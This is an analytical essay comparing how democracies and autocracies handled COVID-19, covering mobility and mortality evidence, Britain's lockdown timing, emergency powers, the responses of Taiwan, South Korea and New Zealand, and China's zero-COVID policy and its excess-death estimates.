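Researchers can use phone location data to measure movement across many countries. The best-known public source is Google's Community Mobility Reports, which used data from people who had turned on location history. Google counted visits to places such as shops, workplaces and transit stations and compared the counts with those for a normal day in January or early February 2020. If a city's stations had 1,000 visits on a typical Monday in January and 400 on a Monday in April, the figure for that April day would be −60 percent.

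These data have several weaknesses in a comparison of regimes:

- Google published no figures for China, so the autocracy with the most elaborate enforcement drops out.
- Smartphone users are richer and more urban than the population as a whole, especially in poor countries, and many autocracies are poor.
- A visit is not a contact. Two people who pass in a park count the same as two who share a crowded office.
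- The baseline is winter in the northern hemisphere and summer in the southern, so some of the change is seasonal.

A harder problem is that people also stay at home without being told to. In many countries movement fell before any order took effect, because people had seen the news from Italy. Where the press is free, frightened citizens may cut their outings in the same week as the government acts, and researchers may then attribute the whole drop to the rule. Compliance also depends on work, since an office worker can obey a lockdown for a month but a street vendor may have to break it within days to eat. Unless a comparison fully accounts for how people earn their living, some of what looks like defiance of an autocrat will be the result of poverty. The finding on movement is plausible, but it does not clearly show that people obey a government because they elected it.

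Mortality data from the same period show a similar pattern. *Accounting for Global COVID-19 Diffusion Patterns, January-April 2020* (Jinjarak, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) tracked daily deaths up to 28 April and found that stricter policies preceded slower growth in deaths. The link was stronger in countries with more democratic freedom, and also in those with older and denser populations. Official death counts are least reliable where freedom is lowest, which could weaken the measured link in autocracies.

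Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, modeled the first wave in 40 countries and found large differences in how well restrictions worked. They worked best in countries such as Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland, and less well in countries such as Singapore, South Africa and France. France and Singapore have very different regimes, so regime type alone does not separate the two groups.

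Trust in government is the obvious alternative, since people who trust the authorities should follow the same rule more closely. The evidence that trust made strict rules more effective is mixed. Across 136 countries, stricter rules went with lower infection and death rates, and the relationship was stronger where political trust was high and democracy was low. But that analysis compared separate estimates for high and low groups without directly testing the difference between them. A direct test used data up to December 2020 and, where possible, pre-pandemic survey answers on confidence in government. It found no significant effect of trust on the relationship between stringency and infections or deaths.

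The direct test is also flawed, because it uses averages over a whole year, which cannot separate the effect of the rules from governments' tightening them as outbreaks grew. That tightening probably explains why each extra point of stringency went with about 88 *more* confirmed cases per million people. The relationship was steeper in democracies, but that alone does not show that restrictions worked less well there. Daily data that follow each country before and after a change in the rules are a better guide, and they give only weak support for an autocratic advantage in compliance.

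### What a week's delay costs

Small differences in speed can matter more than large differences in strictness because an uncontrolled epidemic grows exponentially. If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by:

2^(t/d)

If infections double every three days, delaying a lockdown by a week multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. A country with 10,000 infected people on one Monday would have about 50,000 on the next. If the lockdown then shrinks the epidemic at the same rate in either case, later infections and deaths are also about five times as high, so acting a week earlier would prevent about 80 percent of those deaths. The effect is much smaller when infections grow more slowly. A week's delay multiplies them by 2.6 if they double every five days, and by two if they double every seven.

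Britain is the most closely examined case. On 12 March 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson, alongside his chief medical and scientific advisers, said that closing schools could do more harm than good at that time. Six days later the government announced that it would close them, and on 23 March Johnson ordered a national lockdown. In November 2025 the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000, or nearly half. It also said that earlier and milder restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or conceivably made it unnecessary.

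Critics object that the figure is a model estimate and that it overstates the effect of the legal order. Before the order, people had already begun to stay at home, and on 16 March the government had advised everyone to avoid non-essential contact. In some reconstructions from death records, new infections peaked before the lockdown began. Critics also point out that the estimate covers only the first wave. An earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, so some of the deaths might only have been delayed.

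The objection about voluntary change is serious, but the estimate already reflects some slowing. The formula halves the deaths if infections doubled about once in the week before lockdown. If they had doubled every three days, the reduction would have been 80 percent. Critics can fairly dispute how much more the epidemic had slowed, and the figure of 23,000 is much less certain than it sounds. The objection about later waves is weaker, because doctors had better treatments by the summer and vaccination began in December, so a postponed infection was often less dangerous. An earlier lockdown would very probably have saved many lives, even if the number was well below the Inquiry's estimate.

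Britain's delay also seems to have had little to do with the difficulty of overriding citizens' rights in a democracy. Teachers and much of the public were pressing for tougher action. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that he had been afraid to push the prime minister to change course in case the experts were right that an early lockdown would make the winter worse. A government with less faith in its advisers might have locked down sooner, which in this case would have been the better policy.

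### Emergency powers and democratic standards

To act quickly, governments often gave the executive more power. By May 2020 more than 100 countries had enacted emergency legislation, according to Sebhatu and colleagues, who also cite an estimate that 82 countries faced a medium or high risk of democratic decline as a result. Some governments used executive decrees without declaring a formal state of emergency.

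International human rights law allows governments to restrict many freedoms in an emergency, but the restrictions must be necessary, proportionate, temporary and non-discriminatory. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, always stay in force. A strict lockdown can meet these standards if it has an end date and the police enforce it evenly, and a mild one without these safeguards can violate them.

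Many governments violated people's rights during the pandemic. In the Philippines, officials used health checkpoints and curfews to stop and arrest opposition activists and environmental campaigners. Cambodia arrested people for spreading "false" information about the virus, and many governments gave little protection to journalists. Autocracies committed the most violations, though some democracies also committed them. A country's level of democracy before the pandemic only partly predicted how its government behaved.

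These violations were not associated with better public health outcomes. A simple correlation cannot establish whether they helped, because governments facing worse outbreaks may also be more tempted to abuse their powers, which would hide any benefit. Undercounting would have the opposite effect, making repressive governments look more successful than they were. Still, one would expect no benefit from measures such as arresting journalists, which do not reduce contact between people as closing a crowded market does.

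Belarus's government was repressive but did little to contain the pandemic, which President Alexander Lukashenko dismissed as "hysteria." Civil society groups stepped in to provide services that the state had neglected. When the same groups helped to start a movement for democracy during the 2020 presidential election, Lukashenko cracked down on them.

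## How Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand kept deaths low

Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand are the democracies people cite most often as proof that a free society can contain an epidemic. All three had very few deaths before most of their people were vaccinated. Taiwan relied on border screening and enforced quarantine, South Korea on testing and tracing, and New Zealand on a closed border and a strict lockdown. Taiwan and New Zealand aimed to eliminate local transmission, but South Korea's government never announced that goal.

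### Taiwan

On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's disease control agency asked the WHO about the reports from Wuhan, and its officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers for symptoms. The government activated its Central Epidemic Command Center on 20 January 2020, a day before confirming the first case. Taiwan had built the command structure after SARS, which killed dozens of people there in 2003. Officials also linked travel records to the national health insurance database, so doctors could see where a patient had recently been.

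From March 2020, everyone who arrived in Taiwan had to quarantine for 14 days, usually at home. Phone companies tracked each person's phone through nearby cell towers, and the system alerted the police if the phone left the area or went dead. People who broke quarantine could be fined up to NT$1 million (about US$33,000). *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes the response as particularly rigorous, with few outbreaks and no need for a lockdown. That is slightly generous, because an outbreak in May 2021 forced the government to close schools and many venues.

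Taiwan's government drew its powers from the Communicable Disease Control Act and a special act of February 2020, which let the head of the command center take any "necessary" measures. Some lawyers thought this clause was so vague that it was a weak legal basis for tracking phones. People in quarantine could petition a court for release. In 2011, the Constitutional Court had upheld the SARS-era law on compulsory quarantine but urged the legislature to add time limits and a quick remedy for people in quarantine. The restrictions on liberty mainly affected travelers and patients' contacts, while most people went to work and school as usual throughout 2020.

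Taiwan gave up on elimination in the spring of 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading too fast to trace. The government switched to preventing severe illness and ended quarantine for arrivals that October. Many of the oldest people had not had a booster shot, and the official COVID-19 death toll rose from about 850 at the end of 2021 to more than 15,000 a year later. Boyd and colleagues find that Taiwan's cumulative excess mortality turned from negative to positive in June 2022.

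### South Korea

In 2015 a traveler brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, to South Korea. It spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals. South Korea then gave regulators the power to approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. They used it on 4 February 2020 to approve the first commercial COVID-19 kit, about a week after health officials had asked companies to develop one. The country also amended its Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act to let health officials obtain the phone locations and card payments of patients and suspected contacts without a warrant, and to require them to publish where patients had been.

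South Korea never had a national lockdown, though it closed schools, limited gatherings and shut nightclubs at various times. It contained a large outbreak at a church in Daegu in February and March 2020 mostly by testing and isolating people. South Korea is the best example of what Stasavage recommends, because its elected legislature had debated the emergency powers years before anyone needed them.

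South Korea intruded on privacy more than Taiwan did. Officials published patients' movements in such detail that neighbors could sometimes identify them, and the government cut back the disclosures after the National Human Rights Commission objected in March 2020. In May, after an outbreak in Seoul's Itaewon nightlife district, officials obtained the phone records of roughly 10,000 people who had been nearby. Some of the clubs served gay customers, who had particular reason to fear being identified. The Constitutional Court upheld the tracing power in 2024, but a Seoul court had suspended the requirement to show a vaccine pass in shops in January 2022.

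South Korea began a return to normal life in November 2021, reversed it in December as hospitals filled, and lifted most distancing rules in April 2022 after a huge Omicron wave. The official death toll rose from about 5,600 at the end of 2021 to about 32,000 a year later.

Deaths from all causes also rose sharply. South Korea recorded about 318,000 deaths in 2021 and 373,000 in 2022, while Taiwan's total rose from about 184,000 to 208,000. Both increases equal roughly 100 deaths per 100,000 people, and population aging explains only a small part of them. Deaths stayed high in 2023, at about 353,000 in South Korea and 205,000 in Taiwan. Their early success therefore postponed some deaths as well as preventing others, although most people were vaccinated before the virus reached them.

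### New Zealand

New Zealand had little experience of SARS or MERS. The review *Preparing for the next pandemic* (2025) notes that the country began with an influenza plan but adapted quickly. The government closed the border to most foreigners in March 2020 and locked the country down on 26 March. Boyd and colleagues explain that a lockdown aimed at elimination lasts a few weeks, until there is evidence of zero transmission, and people can then mix freely without an immediate resurgence. A country that only aims to slow the virus has to keep tightening and loosening its rules.

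The method works only if infected travelers stay out of the community. According to *Case Brief* (2022), by the New Zealand law firm Franks Ogilvie, everyone arriving in the country between 10 April 2020 and 28 February 2022 had to enter a government-run quarantine facility. Citizens abroad therefore needed one of a limited number of rooms to return home.

New Zealanders challenged both the lockdown and the quarantine system in court. According to *Part 5* of the Office of the Auditor-General's review of the response, judges found the first nine days of lockdown justified but unlawful. By the time they ruled, Parliament had passed a COVID-19 law to supply the powers. In *Grounded Kiwis Group Incorporated v Minister of Health* (2022), the High Court of New Zealand ruled on quarantine between 1 September and 17 December 2021, when most places were allocated through an online system that worked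 like a lottery. The court did not object to quarantine itself, but held that this system could not properly respect citizens' right to enter their country, and that a fairer one was available and compatible with the health strategy. The Chief Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, wrote that the booking system had caused "immense stress and frustration" for tens of thousands of people.

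The Delta variant began spreading in New Zealand in August 2021, and Auckland, the country's largest city, went into a long lockdown. On 4 October Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern hinted at a change of strategy but did not say what would replace elimination, according to The Spinoff's account of the first official inquiry report. The country then moved to a "traffic light" system of restrictions that relied heavily on vaccination.

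That inquiry, the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, reported in two phases. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2024) urged governments to build public health capacity so that leaders have more options, and to be open about trade-offs. It most strongly criticised compulsory measures. According to the NZ Herald, it found that some vaccine requirements were too broad and lasted too long, and that the resulting loss of trust could weaken the response to a future pandemic.

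The Royal Commission's second-phase report, also titled *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), examined February 2021 to October 2022. It concluded that elimination had saved many lives and that most decisions were considered and appropriate, but that the government adapted too late to new variants. Officials should have started work on an alternative to elimination much earlier in 2021, and the Auckland lockdown lasted longer than necessary, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026). Scoop's *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report*, a release from the government that succeeded Ardern's party in office, says the Auckland region spent more than six months in lockdown in total.

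The commission recommended planning the exit from elimination at the start. According to *Covid-19 Inquiry*, by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, it advised leaders to present elimination as temporary and called for an outside trigger, such as an independent board or a duty to report to Parliament, to force regular reviews. In July 2026 the government accepted all 63 recommendations from the inquiry's two phases in some form, but only 21 in full, as Lynch (2026) reported in *Government response to Covid19 investigation*.

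New Zealand's cumulative excess mortality stayed negative until April 2023 and reached only 20 per 100,000 by the end of that year. The Royal Commission puts deaths that COVID-19 caused or contributed to at about 5,500, or roughly 105 per 100,000. Excess mortality was lower partly because the border closure and lockdowns also kept out influenza and other infections, and the deaths this prevented offset many of those from COVID-19. Some of the people who died with the virus would also have died in the same period without it.

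### Comparing strategies

The strongest numbers in favor of elimination come from Boyd and colleagues, who compared 193 jurisdictions over 2020 and 2021. By their count, five explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. These five averaged −2.1 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 166.5 elsewhere. Some earlier studies had also put South Korea in the elimination group.

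The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 188 other jurisdictions include many poor countries. Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 312 excess deaths per 100,000. The 35 countries in the study's high-income region, which include Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, averaged 28. An advantage of around 30 deaths per 100,000 over other rich countries would still be large, but much smaller than the headline figures suggest. The data also stop before Omicron reached most of the elimination countries.

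Boyd and colleagues also tested whether longer border closures went with lower mortality. They did on islands, but not elsewhere. Across 36 islands, each extra day of full closure went with a reduction of 0.006 in the cube root of excess deaths per 100,000, after adjusting for national income. At that rate, 200 more days of closure would go with a drop from 125 excess deaths per 100,000 (cube root 5) to about 55 (cube root 3.8).

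The estimate shrinks after controlling for government corruption. For the 19 islands with corruption data, it is 0.004 a day before the control is added, so 200 days would reduce the 125 deaths to 74. The control halves it to 0.002, leaving 97 deaths, and the relationship is no longer statistically significant. According to the paper, well-governed islands may have carried out all their health measures better. With so few islands, the model cannot really separate the two explanations.

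Another reason for doubt is that the six Pacific states that closed for longest all have an estimated excess mortality of exactly 0.0, which looks more like an assumption about places the virus had barely reached than a count of deaths. Remote islands can also keep a virus out more easily and for longer, whatever their government's strategy.

*A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes* (Summers, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by comparing only the six rich island countries in the OECD.

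| Country | Main strategy | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Exclusion and elimination | 20 |
| Australia | Exclusion and elimination | 137 |
| Iceland | Suppression and mitigation | 137 |
| Japan | Suppression and mitigation | 226 |
| Ireland | Suppression and mitigation | 229 |
| United Kingdom | Suppression and mitigation | 390 |

These rates do not adjust for age, which makes Japan look worse because its population is older. Iceland matched Australia's rate without a lockdown, which complicates the case for elimination. Public Health Expert Briefing, a New Zealand series in which the researchers summarized their results, attributes this to intensive measures, especially extensive testing, and adds that Iceland did eliminate the virus for a time in 2020. New Zealand had the lowest median stringency of the six and Australia the highest, so elimination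 does not guarantee fewer restrictions.

Neither study found that the strict approach clearly damaged the economy. Australia, New Zealand and Ireland had the best combined results on growth and unemployment, though multinational technology and drug companies contributed much to Ireland's figures. The studies share three authors, all New Zealand researchers who have long argued for elimination, so neither independently confirms the other.

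### Did democracy make the difference?

All six of those islands are democracies, yet Britain's excess mortality was almost 20 times New Zealand's, so democracy was clearly not enough to keep deaths low. It was not necessary in the first two years either. Boyd and colleagues' regional averages imply that China and Singapore both ended 2021 with between −10 and 10 excess deaths per 100,000, although the estimate for China depends on the quality of its data.

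The democratic explanation fits Vietnam, a one-party state, even less well. Vietnam shares a long land border with China and was much poorer than the other successful countries. The government suspended flights from China at the start of February 2020, traced the contacts of contacts and held tens of thousands of people in quarantine camps, many run by the army. By April 2021 it had reported only 35 deaths in a population of about 97 million. The Delta variant arrived before most people had been vaccinated. Soldiers enforced a severe lockdown in Ho Chi Minh City, and the country's official death toll passed 30,000 by the end of the year. The government abandoned its zero-case policy that October.

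Singapore, which Landman and Smallman-Raynor classify as an autocracy, also used lessons from SARS. It combined quarantine, digital tracing and an early lockdown, and eased its border rules from August 2021, after a fast vaccination campaign. Its main failure was in the crowded dormitories for foreign workers, where the virus spread widely in 2020. The workers could not vote against the government, which confined them there for months.

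Early success against COVID-19 matched experience with an earlier coronavirus more closely than it matched regime type. Taiwan, Singapore and Vietnam had fought SARS, and South Korea had fought MERS. But New Zealand succeeded without that experience, and Canada, where SARS killed 44 people, had about 80 official COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by the end of 2021, compared with about 4 in Taiwan. An earlier outbreak seems to help mainly when the government responds with new laws, laboratories and trained staff, as South Korea did.

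Geography made the task easier. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea is almost one for travelers, because its only land border is the fortified one with North Korea. Boyd and colleagues found negative excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 in seven jurisdictions, six of them islands. The exception was Mongolia, a landlocked democracy between Russia and China, which kept its border fully closed for 406 days. Vietnam also kept the virus out for a long time despite its land borders, while Britain did not try to, even though it is an island.

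Democracy had a clearer effect on what people could do about the burdens of the response. In Singapore, ministers promised that data from the national tracing app would be used only for contact tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations. Parliament then limited that use to serious crimes. Courts in South Korea and New Zealand could overrule the government, but often did so too late to help. New Zealand's High Court ruled against the quarantine lottery in April 2022, two months after compulsory quarantine had ended.

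## China's zero-COVID policy from containment to collapse

China pursued elimination, as Taiwan and New Zealand did, but with more coercion and for longer. It had almost no COVID-19 deaths from the spring of 2020 to the end of 2021. In the winter of 2022–23, about nine in ten people caught the virus within two months. Independent estimates of the excess deaths range from about 0.7 million to 1.9 million.

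### How the policy worked

*Assessing the feasibility of sustaining SARS-CoV-2 local containment in China* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes the response that a single infection set off in Beijing. Investigators had 24 hours to trace the infected person's close contacts, who then spent at least 14 days in a central quarantine facility. Everyone in the affected housing compound stayed at home until 14 days after the last case there, while community workers brought supplies. Health workers tested the whole surrounding area, often several times, and had to finish each round within three days.

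Laboratories could test whole cities because they mixed samples from ten people, ran one test on the mixture, and retested people individually only if it was positive. This method saves the most tests when infections are rare. If one person in 10,000 has the virus, about one mixture in 1,000 is positive, and a city of 10 million needs little more than a million tests. If one person in 100 has it, nearly one mixture in ten is positive, and the city needs almost twice as many.

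People outside the formal government did much of the daily work. Thornton explains in *Grid Meets Web* that Chinese cities had already divided their neighborhoods into "grids" of roughly 10,000 square meters, each with a few dedicated staff. Within a day of Wuhan's lockdown, the National Health Commission ordered local governments to use the grids against the virus. Grid workers monitored residents' health and movements and enforced quarantine, although they had no legal power to seal buildings or stop people from seeking medical help.

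Local governments and the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba introduced health codes in February 2020. A phone app combined the user's answers with location records and official data to produce a colored code. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant a week of isolation, and red meant two weeks of mandatory quarantine. No law clearly required anyone to install the app, but people needed a green code to take public transport or enter public places. By contrast, the apps that used Apple and Google's technology only warned people who had been near a confirmed case.

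Local officials could change the rules behind the health codes, and some abused that power. In June 2022, customers who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in Zhengzhou. Thornton reports that the codes of 1,317 depositors changed suspiciously, which kept many of them off public transport or trapped them at the railway station. After a public outcry, the authorities disciplined five officials.

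### Why local officials enforced it so strictly

Beijing left enforcement largely to local officials and punished those who let outbreaks grow. *Battle to Survive* (Guo and Grépin, 2024) reports that about 3,000 officials in or near Wuhan were disciplined in the first four months of 2020. During the Delta outbreak of August 2021, the authorities punished more than 30 people, including mayors and the heads of hospitals and airports (Fortune, 2021). William Zheng of the South China Morning Post counted more than 70 officials sacked or disciplined within a month in the spring of 2022.

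Guo and Grépin tested whether these punishments changed policy elsewhere. They collected 131 state media reports of punishments between May 2020 and September 2022, grouped them into eight clusters, and looked for changes in provincial policy when each cluster began and ended. Provinces tightened containment after officials were punished, even if they had no new outbreak, and the effect was stronger closer to the event. Provinces also cut economic support.

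The punishments coincided with outbreaks, so officials in other provinces may have feared the virus more than dismissal. Every province also saw the same national news, which left no unaffected group for comparison. *Crisis Control in Top-down Bureaucracy* (Gong, Yan and Zhao, 2023) offers some support by comparing individual city and prefecture leaders. It found that those with stronger incentives to seek promotion reacted more strongly to new cases.

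Local officials often went beyond their orders. In April 2022 the city of Shenyang required 56 days of quarantine and monitoring for international arrivals, when the national rule was 21. Beijing sometimes shamed cities for excessive measures. The virologist Jin Dongyan said in the South China Morning Post's *Why China's local officials will remain caught in zero-Covid 'paradox'* that officials could lose their posts either for overdoing containment or for failing at it. The widespread overenforcement suggests they feared an outbreak more than punishment for overdoing containment.

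### What it achieved before Omicron

Mainland China had recorded 4,634 COVID-19 deaths by May 2020, according to *Health system resilience and pandemic response*, and very few over the next year and a half. When Delta spread in August 2021, China had not reported a COVID-19 death for more than six months. Allowing for undercounting does not raise the toll much. Li (2025), in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*, cites a model estimate of about 17,900 excess deaths over 2020 and 2021, with a range of 7,540 to 30,100. Even the top of that range is about 2 deaths per 100,000 people.

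From August 2021 the government called its policy "dynamic zero". It accepted that infections would keep arriving from abroad but aimed to stop each outbreak quickly. *Threshold conditions for curbing COVID-19 with a dynamic zero-case policy* counts 101 outbreaks that China had cleared by the end of May 2022. *Marginal effects of public health measures and COVID-19 disease burden in China* examined 18 outbreaks, each of which lasted less than a month and had no more than 2,500 confirmed cases. Most people outside the affected areas could work, study and travel within the country, and the economy grew by about 8 percent in 2021.

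### Why Omicron was harder to contain

Suppose that each infected person infects *R* others on average when nobody intervenes. To make an outbreak shrink, a government has to prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/R

Wang and colleagues put *R* at 6.4 for Delta, 7.5 for BA.1, the first Omicron strain to spread widely, and 9.5 for its successor BA.2. To keep an outbreak from growing, officials therefore had to prevent 84, 87 and 89 percent of infections, respectively. For the original virus, with an *R* of 2.5 to 3, the share was 60 to 67 percent. Between Delta and BA.2, the share of infections that officials could miss fell from 16 percent to 11 percent, or by about a third.

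Omicron also spread too fast for the testing schedule. *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimated from Shanghai's outbreak in early March 2022 that each case led to 3.4 others, even with masks and vaccines. Its figures imply that infections doubled about every three days. A round of mass testing could take that long, so the outbreak might double during a single round. Clinics gave little early warning, because most infected people under 80 had no symptoms.

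Wang and colleagues simulated Omicron outbreaks in a Chinese city and found that the measures that had worked against earlier variants contained neither BA.1 nor BA.2. Tighter limits on movement and repeated rounds of mass testing could still contain both, but cities had to restrict far more people, and do it sooner, to get the same result.

### Shanghai and the cost of constant testing

Shanghai had been known for small, targeted lockdowns. On 26 March 2022 a member of its expert team said the city could not lock down because it mattered too much to the economy. Two days later the authorities began locking down the city one half at a time, and soon confined most of its 25 million residents to their homes. Many people ran short of food, and officials at first separated infected young children from their parents. The city reported more than 620,000 infections by mid-May and did not lift the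 general lockdown until 1 June.

*Response to global public health emergency* attributes the disaster to Shanghai's failure to use citywide testing and restrictions as Tianjin had in January. Shanghai had 53 times as many confirmed cases as Tianjin but less than twice the population. Acting early probably helped Tianjin a great deal, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit because Tianjin faced BA.1, while Shanghai faced the more transmissible BA.2.

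After the Shanghai lockdown, many large cities required residents to take a test every two or three days to use public transport or enter shops. The central government left local governments to pay for this testing just as their income was shrinking. Revenue from land sales, on which they depended heavily, fell 23 percent in 2022. Guangdong province alone spent about 71 billion yuan (around $10 billion) on pandemic control that year. National economic growth slowed to 3 percent, against a target of about 5.5 percent.

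### The protests and the reopening

On 11 November 2022 the government loosened its rules with twenty measures. It cut central quarantine for close contacts from seven days to five, followed by three days at home, and told officials to stop tracing the contacts of contacts. But it kept the goal of dynamic zero, so local officials had to stop outbreaks with weaker tools. Some cities relaxed testing and then brought it back. By late November the country was reporting about 40,000 new infections a day, more than at any earlier point in the pandemic.

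On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, killed at least ten people. Much of the city had been under restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed that barriers had trapped residents or delayed the fire engines. Officials denied this, and one suggested that some residents' ability to rescue themselves had been too weak.

Protests spread over the following weekend to Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and dozens of university campuses. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. Some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down, an extremely rare public demand in China. Police broke up the gatherings and detained participants, but several cities eased their restrictions within days.

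The ten measures announced on 7 December 2022 ended most of the zero-COVID system. People with mild or asymptomatic infections could isolate at home, and the government dropped most mass testing and health code checks. On 8 January 2023 it downgraded COVID-19's legal status and reopened the borders.

The effect of the protests is hard to separate from that of the virus. The government had begun to loosen the rules two weeks before the fire, and the remaining measures were already too weak to contain infections. Some kind of reopening was therefore likely even without the protests. The protests may have sped it up, since stricter lockdowns were the only way back to zero cases and had become politically dangerous.

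*Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from 'zero-COVID'* estimates that infections doubled every 1.6 days in early and mid-December and that 97 percent of the population caught the virus that month. The lowest estimate in its sensitivity tests is 90 percent. A slower reopening would have spread patients over more weeks and given hospitals a better chance of treating them.

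### Why there was no planned exit

The government had clear warnings about reopening unprepared. In May 2022, Cai and colleagues, most of them based at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a model of such a reopening. They divided the population by age and vaccination status, introduced 20 infected people, and simulated six months of the epidemic without strict controls. They projected 1.55 million deaths and a peak demand for about a million intensive care beds, when China had 64,000.

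About three-quarters of the projected deaths were among unvaccinated people aged 60 and over. About 52 million people in that age group were not fully vaccinated in March 2022, and vaccinating them would have reduced deaths by 61 percent. Raising coverage in this age group to 97 percent and treating at least half of all symptomatic patients with antiviral drugs could have reduced deaths to roughly the number caused by a flu season in China, about 88,000.

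Hong Kong had already shown how deadly Omicron could be where few of the oldest people were fully vaccinated. It had recorded only 213 COVID-19 deaths before Omicron began spreading widely in early 2022. By the end of 2021, over 70 percent of its people were fully vaccinated, but only about a quarter of those aged 80 and over were, according to *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves in Hong Kong*. Smith, Hakim and colleagues (2022) counted 5,906 deaths between 6 January and 21 March in *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage*, and found the death rate among the highest anywhere since the pandemic began. By 21 May the toll had passed 9,100, or about 122 per 100,000 people, and 71 percent of the dead were over 80.

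Vaccination rates among older people were also low in mainland China. In March 2022 only half of people over 80 had completed their first course of vaccination, and a fifth had received a booster. By November the figures had risen to about two-thirds and 40 percent. China had initially prioritized healthy working-age adults, and many older people later saw little reason to get vaccinated because the virus was hardly circulating. Boosters mattered even more because China's own vaccines were less effective against Omicron and the government had not approved foreign mRNA vaccines for its citizens.

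Local officials' incentives probably made this worse. Guo and Grépin note that officials tend to neglect goals that do not count toward promotion. That spring, a mayor could lose his job over a few hundred infections, but was at much less risk if many of the city's 85-year-olds had not had a booster. Testing also used money and staff that a vaccination drive needed.

Changing course was also hard because Xi had made the policy his own. Official media presented it as proof that China's political system was superior. In May 2022 the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, vowed to fight anyone who distorted, questioned or rejected it. A Communist Party congress was due to give Xi a third term as leader in October. According to Thornton, editorials in the *People's Daily* that month warned officials not to relax.

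Experts who disagreed had little protection. In the summer of 2021 Zhang Wenhong, a leading infectious disease doctor in Shanghai, suggested that China would eventually have to live with the virus. A former health minister attacked the idea, and nationalists online accused Zhang of plagiarism. His university cleared him. When the head of the WHO called zero-COVID unsustainable in May 2022, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Cai and colleagues could still publish their warning in an English-language journal, but nobody could use it to campaign openly.

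This resembles Sen's account of the Chinese famine, but a lack of democracy does not fully explain the failure. Singapore, also an autocracy, treated containment as a temporary step until it had vaccinated vulnerable people, and had a much lower death rate than Hong Kong in its Omicron waves. New Zealand, a democracy, was slow to plan its exit too, though it vaccinated older people first.

### How many people died after the reopening

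China's health authorities reported about 60,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals up to 12 January 2023, and about 81,000 up to 30 January. These figures exclude deaths at home. The government has not published a complete national death register, so researchers have had to estimate the total indirectly.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) produced the highest of the main estimates in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*. They first counted obituaries of current and retired staff at two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin. Deaths among the Beijing staff in December 2022 were about five times the expected number. To extend the result to other provinces, they measured searches for terms such as "crematorium" on Baidu, China's main search engine, and assumed that the percentage rise in deaths was proportional to the percentage rise in searches. They then multiplied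 each province's estimated percentage rise in deaths by its normal number of deaths.

The central estimate was 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a 95 percent interval of 0.71 to 4.43 million. That is about 133 deaths per 100,000 people in China's total population of 1.41 billion. The interval is wide because the calculation rests on 203 obituaries from those two months, mostly of very old people who were better off than average.

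Other studies estimated deaths from different evidence. *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023* (Jha, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of 8,004 adults about deaths in their families. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023) relied on online searches for mourning and funeral terms. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation of infections and the resulting deaths, which is not quite the same as measuring excess mortality.

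| Source | Evidence | Period | Deaths | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | Deaths in hospitals | 9 December–30 January | 81,000 | 6 |
| Huang and colleagues | Internet searches | December–February | 0.71 million | 51 |
| Jha and colleagues | Family survey | December–January | 1.35 million | 96 |
| Du and colleagues | Epidemic model | December–February | 1.41 million (1.14–1.73 million) | 100 |
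| Xiao and colleagues | Obituaries and internet searches | December–January | 1.87 million (0.71–4.43 million) | 133 |

In *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy*, Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and rated all the national excess death estimates as at high risk of bias. They trace much of the disagreement to the number of deaths each team expected in normal times. But most of the gap between Huang and colleagues' estimate and Xiao and colleagues' comes from how many people each team thinks died. Huang and colleagues' figure for expected deaths is higher, but it covers three months, while Xiao and colleagues' covers two. Using Huang and colleagues' monthly baseline would lower Xiao and colleagues' excess death estimate only from 1.87 million to about 1.71 million.

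The best check on Xiao and colleagues' estimates comes from two studies of official death records in Shanghai, which the review rated much more highly. Deaths were 154 percent above normal in one town and 174 percent in one district. Xiao and colleagues' estimate for all of Shanghai is 176 percent, so their method seems to have worked well there. This does not confirm their national total, because Shanghai has an old population and had vaccinated fewer of its elderly than many provinces. Expected deaths in the district were also estimated mainly from the zero-COVID years, when mortality may have been unusually low.

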